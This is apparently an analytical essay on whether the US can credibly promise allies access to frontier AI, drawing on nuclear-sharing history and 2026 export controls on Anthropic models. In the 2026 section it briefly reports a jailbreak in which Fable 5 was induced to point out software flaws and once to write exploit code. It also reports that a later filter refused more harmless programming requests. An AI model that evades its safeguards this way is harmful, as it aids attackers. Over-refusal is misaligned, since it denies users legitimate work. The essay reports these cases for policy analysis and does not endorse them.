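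Sputnik explains the timing better than it explains why Britain was the ally that benefited. Britain got the most help after it had shown that it could develop nuclear weapons without it. Under the 1958 amendment, now in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, the United States can supply nuclear material for weapons only to a country that "has made substantial progress" in developing them. Joe Pitt-Rashid, a British defence official, told the House of Lords International Agreements Committee that the agreement was "premised" on Britain being an independent nuclear power (*Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement*, 2024). A defence ministry has reason to stress its country's independence, but the wording of the law supports him.

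### Skybolt, Nassau and the French choice

Britain soon became dependent again. In 1960 it cancelled its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, and planned to buy Skybolt, an American missile launched from bombers. The Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt in late 1962 after high costs and failed tests. This left Britain without a replacement for Blue Streak, and it didn't require bad faith on the administration's part.

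Macmillan met President Kennedy that December at Nassau. Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles, which would carry British warheads on British submarines. Britain would assign the submarines to NATO but could use them alone if its "supreme national interests" were at stake. Stoddart's *The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement and the 1980 Trident Decision* describes the resulting 1963 sales agreement as an extension of the 1958 arrangements. Submarines are harder to find than bombers, so Britain ended up with a better weapon than the one it had lost. Britain also had something to offer, since American Polaris submarines were already using a base in Scotland.

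Kennedy offered Polaris to France on similar terms, but President Charles de Gaulle refused in January 1963. France had no submarines that could launch the missiles and no warheads that fit them, and de Gaulle wanted a force that didn't depend on an ally. France had tested a bomb in 1960, so a successful test didn't guarantee an ally as much help as Britain received. France built its own bombers, missiles and submarines, although its first nuclear bombers relied on American-made aircraft for refuelling in flight.

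France's first missile submarine entered service in 1971, three years after Britain's first Polaris patrol. The independent route was slower and more expensive, but Washington could not cancel the French missiles. Pitt-Rashid said the American agreement had "certainly saved us a lot of money", though he could not say how much.

The British arrangement has lasted. The agreement's provisions on transfers of nuclear material and equipment used to need renewal every few years, but in July 2024 the two governments signed an amendment that deletes the expiry date (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Amendment to the Agreement*, 2024). The Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact* reports that they submitted it to both Congress and Parliament. Some members of the Lords objected that Parliament would lose its regular chance to examine the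 arrangement. Pitt-Rashid had described some of the changes as "housekeeping" but withdrew the word under questioning.

Lord Verdirame, who supported the amendment, argued that the 1958 agreement already required both countries' consent to end it, according to UK Defence Journal's *Lords urge AUKUS expansion to Canada, Japan, South Korea*. The Hyde Park memorandum contained almost the same condition and was useless within two years, so the wording can't explain why the 1958 agreement lasted. By then Congress had approved the exchange in law, and Britain had its own weapons programme that American scientists could learn from.

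### Devices for AI promises

A law guaranteeing allied access would avoid the weakness of the wartime agreements. Congress could name the allies and forbid the government to suspend their access for more than, say, 30 days without a vote. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests a formal treaty when the stakes are highest. But a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a later American law can override it within the United States. Presidents also withdraw from treaties, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Most guarantees would include an exception for emergencies, and the leading state would probably decide what counted as one.

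An ally could instead sign a ten-year contract with an AI company and sue if the company stopped supplying it. This would help if the company chose to stop, but much less if the US government ordered it to stop, as happened in June 2026, because contracts commonly excuse a supplier when delivery becomes illegal. Contracts for technology that doesn't exist yet are also hard to write, as the Skybolt case shows. A promise of "the next model" is worth little if the company shelves that model. Access parity, a guarantee that the ally's market gets the same models as the American market at the same time, is easier to check, but it gives the ally nothing if the company keeps its best model off the market everywhere.

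Fearon's remedy is for the rising state to transfer some of its new power to other states. In older European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too, which reduced their reason to attack it. The United States could similarly place chips or model weights in an ally's territory. But the developer might encrypt the weights and keep the key, and the chips would need spare parts and software updates. American nuclear forces in Britain show that a host doesn't automatically get a say. American aircraft arrived in 1948 without an explicit agreement on their use. *A matter of joint decision* traces the consultation procedures that the two governments settled in 1958.

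A copy of the weights that the ally can run by itself is better protection, but it becomes outdated. An ally that needs three years to rebuild its own programme wants a copy that will stay useful for that long. At the current pace of progress, one copy probably would not stay useful for three years, so the ally would need regular new copies, which the leading state could stop sending.

The leading state also has less reason to break its promise if the ally could withhold something in response. This threat works best when the ally supplies something continuously. Britain could hand over its uranium stockpile only once, whereas American chip factories need regular maintenance for their Dutch lithography machines. The Netherlands could slow that maintenance if the United States withdrew its AI access, but doing so would also hurt ASML, the machines' manufacturer, and invite retaliation. The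 United States could also pay other companies to develop substitutes, so the protection would last only until those were ready.

**A deposit** would make breaking the promise expensive. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes a speculative arrangement in which both sides leave something valuable with a neutral party, and a side that breaks the agreement loses its deposit, perhaps to the other side. In the invented example, the leading state could gain $35 billion by raising its prices. If it saw a 70% chance that the neutral party would rule against it, the deposit would have to exceed $50 billion (35 / 0.7) to deter it. Congress would be unlikely to approve that much for one ally. The two sides would also have to agree on a judge and a safe place for the money, since the American government could freeze dollars held in an American bank.

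Small, reversible steps need less money and less trust. *Sharing the AI Windfall* gives the example of China pausing some frontier AI work without dismantling its programme, so it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. Suppose the ally in the invented example kept a reduced programme going for $0.5 billion a year. If the leading state raised its prices, the ally could fall back on a programme worth $3 billion a year instead of $1 billion.

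| | Ally closes its programme | Ally keeps a reduced programme |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year value if the promise is kept | $60 billion | $55 billion |
| Ten-year value if it is broken after three years | $25 billion | $34 billion |
| Lowest chance of a kept promise that the ally would accept | 43% | 29% |
| Most the leading state could gain by breaking it | $35 billion | $21 billion |

The ally pays $5 billion over ten years for this protection. It can accept a less trustworthy partner, and the partner has less to gain by cheating. However, a reduced programme would stop being useful if the best engineers left. The leading state might also refuse the deal if the point was to close the programme entirely. Some concessions can't be made in small steps. For example, a model's weights either leave the country or stay there. Fearon notes that bargaining over territory leads to war only when even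 the smallest possible transfer would sharply change the military balance.

A record of keeping promises costs less than any of these devices but takes the longest to build. *Sharing the AI Windfall* advises the United States to start making promises about AI benefits in the next few years, and to keep them. Fearon adds that a reputation helps only if the past and present situations are similar enough. Five years of punctual chip deliveries would show that a government keeps promises when doing so requires little sacrifice. They would be weaker evidence that it would keep a promise it could gain $35 billion by breaking, or that the next president would keep the government's promises.

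### If the leading state could break any promise

These devices work only if the leading state would lose something by breaking its word, or if the ally could recover. *Sharing the AI Windfall* raises the possibility that neither condition would hold. Extremely advanced AI might give one country new weapons, enormous wealth or immunity to nuclear attack, so that it could break almost any agreement with few consequences. Allies might refuse to cooperate because they expected this, even if they were wrong, and the essay offers no solution.

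Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. People who deal with each other repeatedly often behave well because cheating would lose them future cooperation, but a dead gunslinger can't punish anyone. An ally with nothing left to withhold would be almost as unable to punish a broken promise.

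Rivals might react more violently than allies. In Fearon's model, a rising state's chance of winning a war increases from *p₁* now to *p₂* later. The declining state attacks now if:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here *c* is what war would cost the declining state, and δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much both states value the future. If δ is 0.9 and the rising state's chance of winning increases from 60% to 66%, the left side is negative (0.594 − 0.6), so the declining state never attacks. If the chance increases to 68%, the left side is 0.012, and the declining state attacks if war would cost it less than 1.2, on a scale where everything in dispute is worth 10. The declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears the terms it would later have to accept. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to the period before one state develops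 AI far beyond human ability, and concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant.

An ally is much less likely to attack, but it might keep its own AI programme or refuse to share its chipmaking technology. The leading state would then lose help when it needed it most.

History partly supports the objection. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and it stopped sharing nuclear information with Britain without much immediate harm to itself. But it still needed uranium, so it resumed negotiations and gave Britain some information in exchange. Very advanced AI could reduce a country's dependence on allies more than the bomb did, for instance by designing substitutes for Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, though building the factories to make those substitutes would still take time.

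| Device | If the leading state became overwhelmingly strong |
|---|---|
| Law or treaty | American courts, voters and Congress might still enforce it, but allies could not |
| Contract or deposit | The loss would be trivial beside its new wealth |
| Record of kept promises | It would have little use for other countries' trust |
| Mutual dependence | It would need the ally until it could replace what the ally supplied |
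| Chips or weights held by the ally | The ally could keep using them but would fall further behind |
| Small, reversible steps | The ally could restart its programme but might never catch up |

The ally's best protection would be something that still worked when the leading state no longer feared any penalty. If the ally independently controlled recent model weights and had enough chips to run them, it would at least have useful AI. This would also be a form of power sharing, and the leading state would have to agree to it before gaining an overwhelming advantage, since it would have no need to afterwards.

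The leading state could also limit what its own AI will do. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests building a system that refuses certain commands that could threaten other states. If the leading state relied on that system for its superiority, these refusals could restrain the state even when no foreign government could. The ally would need proof that the training had worked and that the leading state had no second system without the limits. It would need new proof every time the developer retrained the model, and the leading state could stop allowing inspections once it was strong enough to ignore complaints.

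## How the United States cut off and restored allied access to its strongest models in 2026

The foreign organisations that lost access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026 had relied on offers from the company, not a promise from the American government. The government overrode those offers with a single letter. Most access came back within three weeks, but in September the White House intervened again, this time to keep new models from British safety testers.

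### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't put it on general sale, because the model was so good at finding software flaws that it could help attackers break into systems as well as help defenders repair them. Anthropic instead gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June.

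On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, once each met the company's security requirements. Many ran power, water, healthcare or communications systems, and others maintained software that governments depended on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

A person familiar with the plan named 14 of the countries to the Financial Times, and Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces the list. Most are close American allies. Anthropic chose partners by the importance of their software, so the list also includes India and Switzerland, which have no defence treaty with the United States. Britain isn't on the list, but *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it was one of the few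 countries that could evaluate Mythos from the start.

The European Union had to negotiate for several weeks before Anthropic agreed in early June to give Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, on terms that neither side published. Digital Today reports that Anthropic had told the EU it needed the American government's approval, so EU officials expanded their talks with Washington. The United States therefore already had some control over foreign access before it issued any order. OpenAI had given the EU its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in May.

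### The order of 12 June

President Trump signed an executive order on AI on the day that Anthropic expanded Glasswing. It asked developers to voluntarily let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, ahead of any other "trusted partner". A classified threshold would determine which models were covered. An earlier draft reportedly set the period at 90 days, but lobbying shortened it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order stated that it didn't authorise a licensing requirement for new models.

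On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that put both models under export controls everywhere outside the United States and for every foreign national inside it. Anthropic would need a licence to export the models, re-export them or transfer them within the country, and would face penalties for doing so without one, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It would need a licence to provide Fable 5 to a French hospital, for example, or to a Canadian engineer in its own California offices.

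Earlier American controls had covered chips and, briefly in 2025, model weights as a class. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order was the first export control aimed at particular models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality as requests arrived, so it switched both models off for everyone that night, including Americans. The order didn't affect its other models.

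### The stated reason

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed it could "jailbreak" Mythos, meaning that it could word requests to get around the safeguards. The official said the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to delay the release, and that the model now had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks.

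Anthropic later gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 point out software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The official had referred to Mythos rather than Fable, possibly because the two share an underlying model.

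The order singled out foreigners, which fits the official's wish to protect American systems first. A weakness in the safeguards doesn't explain that choice, since an American criminal could have exploited the same weakness. Officials also worried about insiders and about rivals stealing the model's weights, according to a Bloomberg article in Insurance Journal (2026). Those concerns might justify restricting foreign employees, but a foreign hospital that uses a hosted model never holds the weights.

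Anthropic objected that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick. Its later tests found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If those tests were right, the order denied allies an ability that China already had.

Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak. Before the release, its own teams, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic warned that if one narrow weakness were enough to recall a model, every developer would have to stop releasing models. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted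 a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the danger, but it said the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that the safeguards were very strong, both before and after the company improved them.

### Who got the models back

According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". European leaders had been using the same phrase for themselves, but every partner on the approved list was American. The list included more than 100 partners, among them large companies and government agencies, according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*.

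The department lifted the controls on both models four days later. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic and the government were still discussing when Anthropic's foreign Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

| User | Before the order | 13–25 June | 26–30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved American organisations | Fable 5, and Mythos 5 for some | Neither | Mythos 5 | Both |
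| Foreign Glasswing partners | Fable 5, and possibly Mythos 5 for some | Neither | Neither | Fable 5, with talks continuing on Mythos 5 |
| General public in any country | Fable 5 | Neither | Neither | Fable 5 |

The EU was among those still waiting for access. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that on 1 July a European Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its discussions with Anthropic about Mythos. Chatham House says the EU lost access because of the order, but the EU may never have had working access, since the ban came only days after the agreement.

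In return for the US lifting the controls, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, to search for security problems and repair them, and to help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). In its own list of commitments, Anthropic also promised American officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to help test them, and a large allocation of computing power. It would also send officials its threat reports before publishing them.

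The settlement had drawbacks for foreign customers. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refused more harmless requests during ordinary programming. This affected every user of Fable 5, while only the United States was promised early access and information. The Commerce Department also kept its power to withdraw the models again.

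### The allies' response

The G7 summit in Évian began three days after the order. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries discussed wider access with American officials, mainly Lutnick, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They had in mind a scheme for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies.

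Whether Washington approved whole countries or individual companies would matter a great deal to an ally. Under country-wide approval, the French government could bargain for France to be included, perhaps by offering tighter export controls. But if companies were approved one by one, Washington could admit a few French banks without giving the French government anything or asking it for anything.

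President Macron argued that sharing was in America's interest because nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, pointed out that European and American financial systems are connected, so the United States gains when European banks can defend themselves. Andrea Renda, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, told Fortune that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset".

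The White House replied that it had an open line of communication with its allies. Macron expected progress within weeks. In their joint statement, however, the leaders asked officials to study how frontier AI would affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, which fell well short of an agreement on access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that the meeting with the companies produced nothing conclusive.

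Within a week of the order, more than 100 senior cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries published an open letter asking the government to lift it. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, some prominent critics called the decision an own goal that weakened collective defence. The paper adds that American and European specialists still trusted one another after years of joint operations, but that their governments had no forum for settling such disputes. It proposes a transatlantic working group.

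The dispute carried over to the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Before the meeting, Politico reported that Trump would arrive with unusual leverage because the United States decided which allies could use the most advanced models. In a government test, Mythos had reportedly found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours. Allied military networks may well have similar weaknesses, which gave NATO members a reason to want the model. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, said AI was changing the threats NATO faced and that the alliance had to adapt. Stanciuc nevertheless expected the official programme to barely mention the subject.

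The United Arab Emirates asked to take part in the process. Its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that trusted partners should help apply common standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". None of these governments is reported to have withheld anything from the United States in response. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in late June, while the restrictions were still in place.

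### How the White House came to approve the users

The government's influence soon extended beyond Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, after telling the government who the partners were. The company had planned a general release, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had changed the plan at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The delay affected American customers as well as foreign ones, so it was not aimed at allies.

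In mid-July CNBC reported that Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, now needed government approval for their lists of partners. The companies had previously chosen the partners themselves. According to Quartz (2026), a new programme called Gold Eagle would give a central government body authority over who could use new models. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

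An agreement with the developer was therefore no longer enough for an ally to get access. The EU had spent weeks negotiating with Anthropic over Mythos. A government that wanted the next model would also have to persuade the White House, and the developer could do little to help.

On 4 August the White House presented leading AI companies with the review framework that Trump's June order had called for. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the meeting, and Fortune reports that those present agreed to the framework. The administration decided not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who described the meetings to Axios.

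According to accounts in Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During a review of up to 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log their access. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download, and places no restrictions on them after release.

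The framework also refers to "trusted partners" who would get early access. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* could not establish whether foreign governments could qualify. The EU declined to comment, and Britain didn't reply.

This secrecy makes a bargain harder to reach. Suppose the Netherlands were willing to restrict more of ASML's sales in return for trusted-partner status. It could not judge whether the status was worth the lost revenue without knowing which models it covered, how early access came and what could end it. It might not even know whether governments were eligible.

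In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI and other developers had good reason to agree to the government's requests after it had forced Anthropic's models off the market. Conner's think tank is strongly critical of Trump, but he accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He proposes a law with mandatory disclosure and court review. The proposal concerns American companies and voters, but published rules would also help allies know what to expect.

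RUSI contrasts the American system with the EU's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to a model and evaluate it. The Act publicly sets out the officials' powers and the legal limits on them, whereas the American threshold for reviewing a model is classified.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Leading American developers had voluntarily given it models before releasing them. In return, British testers could find problems that the developers and American officials had missed.

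In September Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, from the institute. The company said that only American organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the government to widen access. Then, on 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the institute until American officials had tested them.

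The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. The official also gave the reason "Because they're American companies" and said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

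If that had long been the policy, the companies had not always followed it. The institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June release. American officials were testing the model in the same period and may have gone first, but the British did not have to wait until after the launch.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions about the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

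The reversal allowed American developers to share unreleased models with the institute again but did not require them to. The institute still depends on each developer's willingness to cooperate and on the US government's continued permission, neither of which the British government controls.

### A short precaution or a revocable favour

One reading of these events is that the United States took a brief security measure. The official who explained the June order said from the start that it might last only a few weeks, and the government lifted it after 18 days. The government had a specific weakness to examine, which Anthropic fixed despite disputing its importance. American users lost access to the models too. The worry about theft was also reasonable. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the AI Security Institute, said in October that AI companies could not stop a hostile state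 from stealing their models.

On this reading, the direct loss was modest. In the invented example from earlier sections, an ally valued access at $8 billion a year. A similar 18-day interruption every year would reduce that value by about 5%, to $7.6 billion. This may overstate the loss, because Anthropic's older models kept working and many customers could switch to them.

The other reading is that allied access is a favour the United States can withdraw whenever it likes. The June order cut off access based on whether users were American, so it treated a Japanese hospital the same as a Chinese weapons laboratory. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, although Anthropic had already selected foreign ones by the same standard. In September, after the weakness in Fable 5 had been fixed, Washington put British testers behind its own. It let them back in after private lobbying,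 but published no rule that another ally could use in the same situation.

There is strong evidence that the US government can revoke allies' access. In four months it barred foreigners from two models, took over approving partners, and withheld newer models from one of its closest allies. Chatham House called the policy volatile in early July, before most of this had happened. An 18-day interruption lasts about 5% of a year, but it could do much more than 5% of the damage of a year-long one if it came during a cyberattack, when a defender most needed the model.

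There is less evidence that the United States used access as a bargaining tool. The reported conditions for lifting the June order bound only Anthropic, and no report mentions a concession by Britain in October. Washington seems to have acted mainly out of concern for its own security and given little thought to its allies. That offers some reassurance to allies that fear blackmail, but it also means that good behaviour would not have protected them. Britain had been helping to test American models when it lost access to the new ones.

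None of the announcements up to the October reversal included a guarantee for an ally. The unpublished framework might contain one, but allies would find it hard to enforce a promise they can't read. Even a published guarantee would need careful terms. A law that barred the government from suspending allied access for more than 30 days without a vote in Congress would not have stopped the June order, which ended after 18 days. The law would have helped the foreign Glasswing partners only if they were still waiting for Mythos 5 on 12 July.

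## How an ally can judge an offer and limit its dependence

An ally whose hospitals, ministries and companies rely on American AI gains a great deal, but it also gives the United States a way to put pressure on it. That pressure could be stronger the more the ally would lose if access stopped and the longer it would take to find a replacement. A government can estimate both before it signs an agreement.

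### How dependence becomes influence

The economist Albert Hirschman explained the link between trade and power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which drew on Nazi Germany's dealings with south-eastern Europe. Either partner can threaten to end a trade, but the threat is stronger if the other side gains a lot from the trade and would find it slow and painful to replace. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's, so a break would have done great harm to Bulgaria and hardly any to Germany.

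Germany often paid its neighbours more than the world price for their crops, which made other customers less attractive to them. A generous offer of AI could have a similar effect. An ally with cheap access to the best American models has little reason to pay for alternatives, and every year its staff become more used to the American models and its software more dependent on them. Hirschman also noticed that businesses that depend on a trade lobby their own government to protect it. A software industry built on American models might urge its government to accept new export controls rather than risk a dispute with Washington.

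In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman looked at networks instead of pairs of countries. International payments and internet traffic pass through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the United States obtained records from SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Ereli's *The Compute Hierarchy* (2026) applies the idea to the chips and data centres behind AI.

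The companies that host frontier models are hubs of this kind, and an ally can be exposed to them without buying anything directly from the United States. For example, a French hospital might rent its record system from a French company whose software sends every request to an American model.

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), Glenn Snyder argued that members of a military alliance fear both being abandoned by their allies and being dragged into conflicts they don't care about. Reducing one danger tends to increase the other. If the Netherlands stops more chip-equipment sales to China, Washington has more reason to keep supplying the Dutch with AI, but China has more reason to retaliate against them.

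Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a possible example. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning governments that they could not combine the Pax Silica Declaration with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was the AI organisation that China had launched in July. But the draft does not mention China, and Brookings points out that its wording could also cover a joint project such as one between Japan and Europe. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

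### What to ask before signing

A government should first list what would stop if it lost access to the AI. Suppose an ally's hospitals use a hosted American model to read scans, its cybersecurity agency uses one to search for intruders, and its tax office uses one to answer letters. A free model could probably handle the letters. The cybersecurity agency may need the newest model, because attackers could have something nearly as good. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a June 2026 workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment, finds that many countries have yet to work out which of their uses need frontier AI and for which "good enough" models would do.

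An ally next needs to find out how fast the harm would build up. The June shutdown took effect within hours. The tax office could let its letters wait, but hospitals that sent the model 1,000 scans a day would have 18,000 unread after 18 days, unless they still employed enough radiologists to read them.

The government also needs to know who could stop the supply, because each danger calls for a different defence. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about countries without frontier AI, distinguishes three levels of risk:

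- **The supplier overcharges.** It raises prices or offers a weaker model the following year. The ally can protect itself by building its software so that it can switch to another company's model, and by not letting its data centres tie it to one developer.
- **The supplier delivers less.** Computing power is scarce, so a company may give it to customers at home or to its own training runs. An ally can't stockpile AI as it stockpiles oil, but it can contract for capacity in several countries and from several firms.
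- **The supplier cuts the ally off.** Leicht thinks no ally can fully avoid this risk, since running a whole economy on its own models and chips would be ruinously expensive. It can put its national-security work in secure data centres at home, and share a weaker developer such as Mistral with other allies as a fallback.

Having several American suppliers helps much more with the first two risks than with the third. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, so in late June a foreign customer of both Anthropic and OpenAI could have been waiting for the newest models from both.

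An ally's options for replacing a lost model depend on how broad the cut-off is. The June order named two models, and some organisations that had received the earlier Mythos Preview kept it throughout, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. An ally could therefore ask for a contract that keeps the previous model running for a year after each new release. That would cost the developer fairly little, but it wouldn't help against an order that covered every model. Only a system the ally runs itself would keep working then, and the ally should practise switching to it before it needs to.

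Finally, the ally should ask what it could withhold in return. Ideally, withholding it would hurt the United States quickly and the ally only slightly. An ally that can't identify anything like this needs more backup than one that, for example, services the machines in American chip factories.

### How much backup to buy

Backup capacity is worth its price if:

yearly chance of a cut-off × loss the backup would prevent > yearly price of the backup

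Suppose that losing American AI for three months would cost an ally $10 billion. The ally could go without a backup, or it could buy one that covers its most important services, those services and its large companies, or the whole economy. The totals below add the price of each backup to the average yearly loss the ally would still face. All the numbers are invented.

| Backup covers | Yearly price | Loss if a cut-off happens | Total per year if the chance is 5% | Total per year if the chance is 15% |
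|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $10 billion | $500 million | $1,500 million |
| Hospitals, power grid and cyber defence | $100 million | $6 billion | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Large companies as well | $350 million | $3 billion | $500 million | $800 million |
| The whole economy | $1,200 million | $1 billion | $1,250 million | $1,350 million |

If the chance is 5%, the ally should protect only its most important services. If it is 15%, the ally should also protect its large companies. Covering the whole economy is a poor choice in both cases.

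Nobody knows how likely a cut-off is, and one shutdown in 2026 is too little evidence for an estimate. But the ally can calculate how likely a cut-off must be for each level of protection to be worth the cost. Protecting the most important services costs $100 million and prevents $4 billion of losses, so it is worthwhile if the ally expects a cut-off more than once in 40 years. Adding the large companies costs another $250 million and prevents another $3 billion of losses, which is worthwhile if the ally expects a cut-off more than once in 12 years. The last step would be worthwhile only if the yearly chance were above 42.5%.

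Backup also gives a supplier less reason to make threats, a benefit the formula leaves out. If backup cuts the damage the supplier could cause from $10 billion to $6 billion, the supplier gains less leverage by threatening it.

The backup also has to be beyond the control of whoever ordered the cut-off. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which Brookings notes leaves it exposed to American decisions. Brookings suggests that allies buy chips together, keep some in reserve, and maintain models with published weights as a fallback. An American order could stop new deliveries, but the chips already in Japan would keep working.

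### Trading data centres for access

Leicht's main proposal is a compute-for-access deal, in which an ally hosts data centres for an AI company and the company guarantees the ally access to frontier models. The ally would ask for at least the same access as the American commercial market.

AI companies need more computing power soon to serve their customers. They may also want to spread it across several countries, in case of a crisis in one of them or a political backlash against data centres at home. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him while Fable 5 was switched off, that a big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months. A country that could offer a gigawatt in one to two years could probably get parity in return, but one that needed four years would have little to bargain with. The ally might have to relax some planning or energy rules for the site,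 though Leicht hopes that the big cloud companies would pay for construction.

Leicht prefers contracts with companies to agreements with the American government, because a government can reopen a deal over any unrelated quarrel. A company that has put billions of dollars into an ally's data centres would lose money if Washington barred it from serving that ally, so it has a reason to lobby for an exemption. The ally gets an advocate that may have more influence in Washington than its own embassy.

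This protection is limited. Tom Reed, the interviewer, objected that if the government thinks a model is dangerous, the developer may be unable to change its mind. He cited a Wired report that the June order came partly because Anthropic had given Mythos to the South Korean company SK Telecom, which officials alleged had ties to China. Leicht accepts that hosting data centres would not be enough to get an ally access to models that the developer keeps off the general market. The ally would also have to agree on security standards with the United States to join a programme like Glasswing or use models reserved for governments.

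Those standards would cover computer security, the general security of the organisations involved, and their links to China. South Korea, for example, could nominate only companies that met them. The data centres would still help by giving somebody in Washington a reason to ask for an exception, but American officials could grant it much more easily if they already trusted the users.

Complete equality is unlikely even then, because RUSI points out that American officials are meant to see new models before any other trusted partner. An allied cybersecurity agency could bargain to be second in line, or for a limit on how long it waits.

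### Whether the June shutdown broke parity

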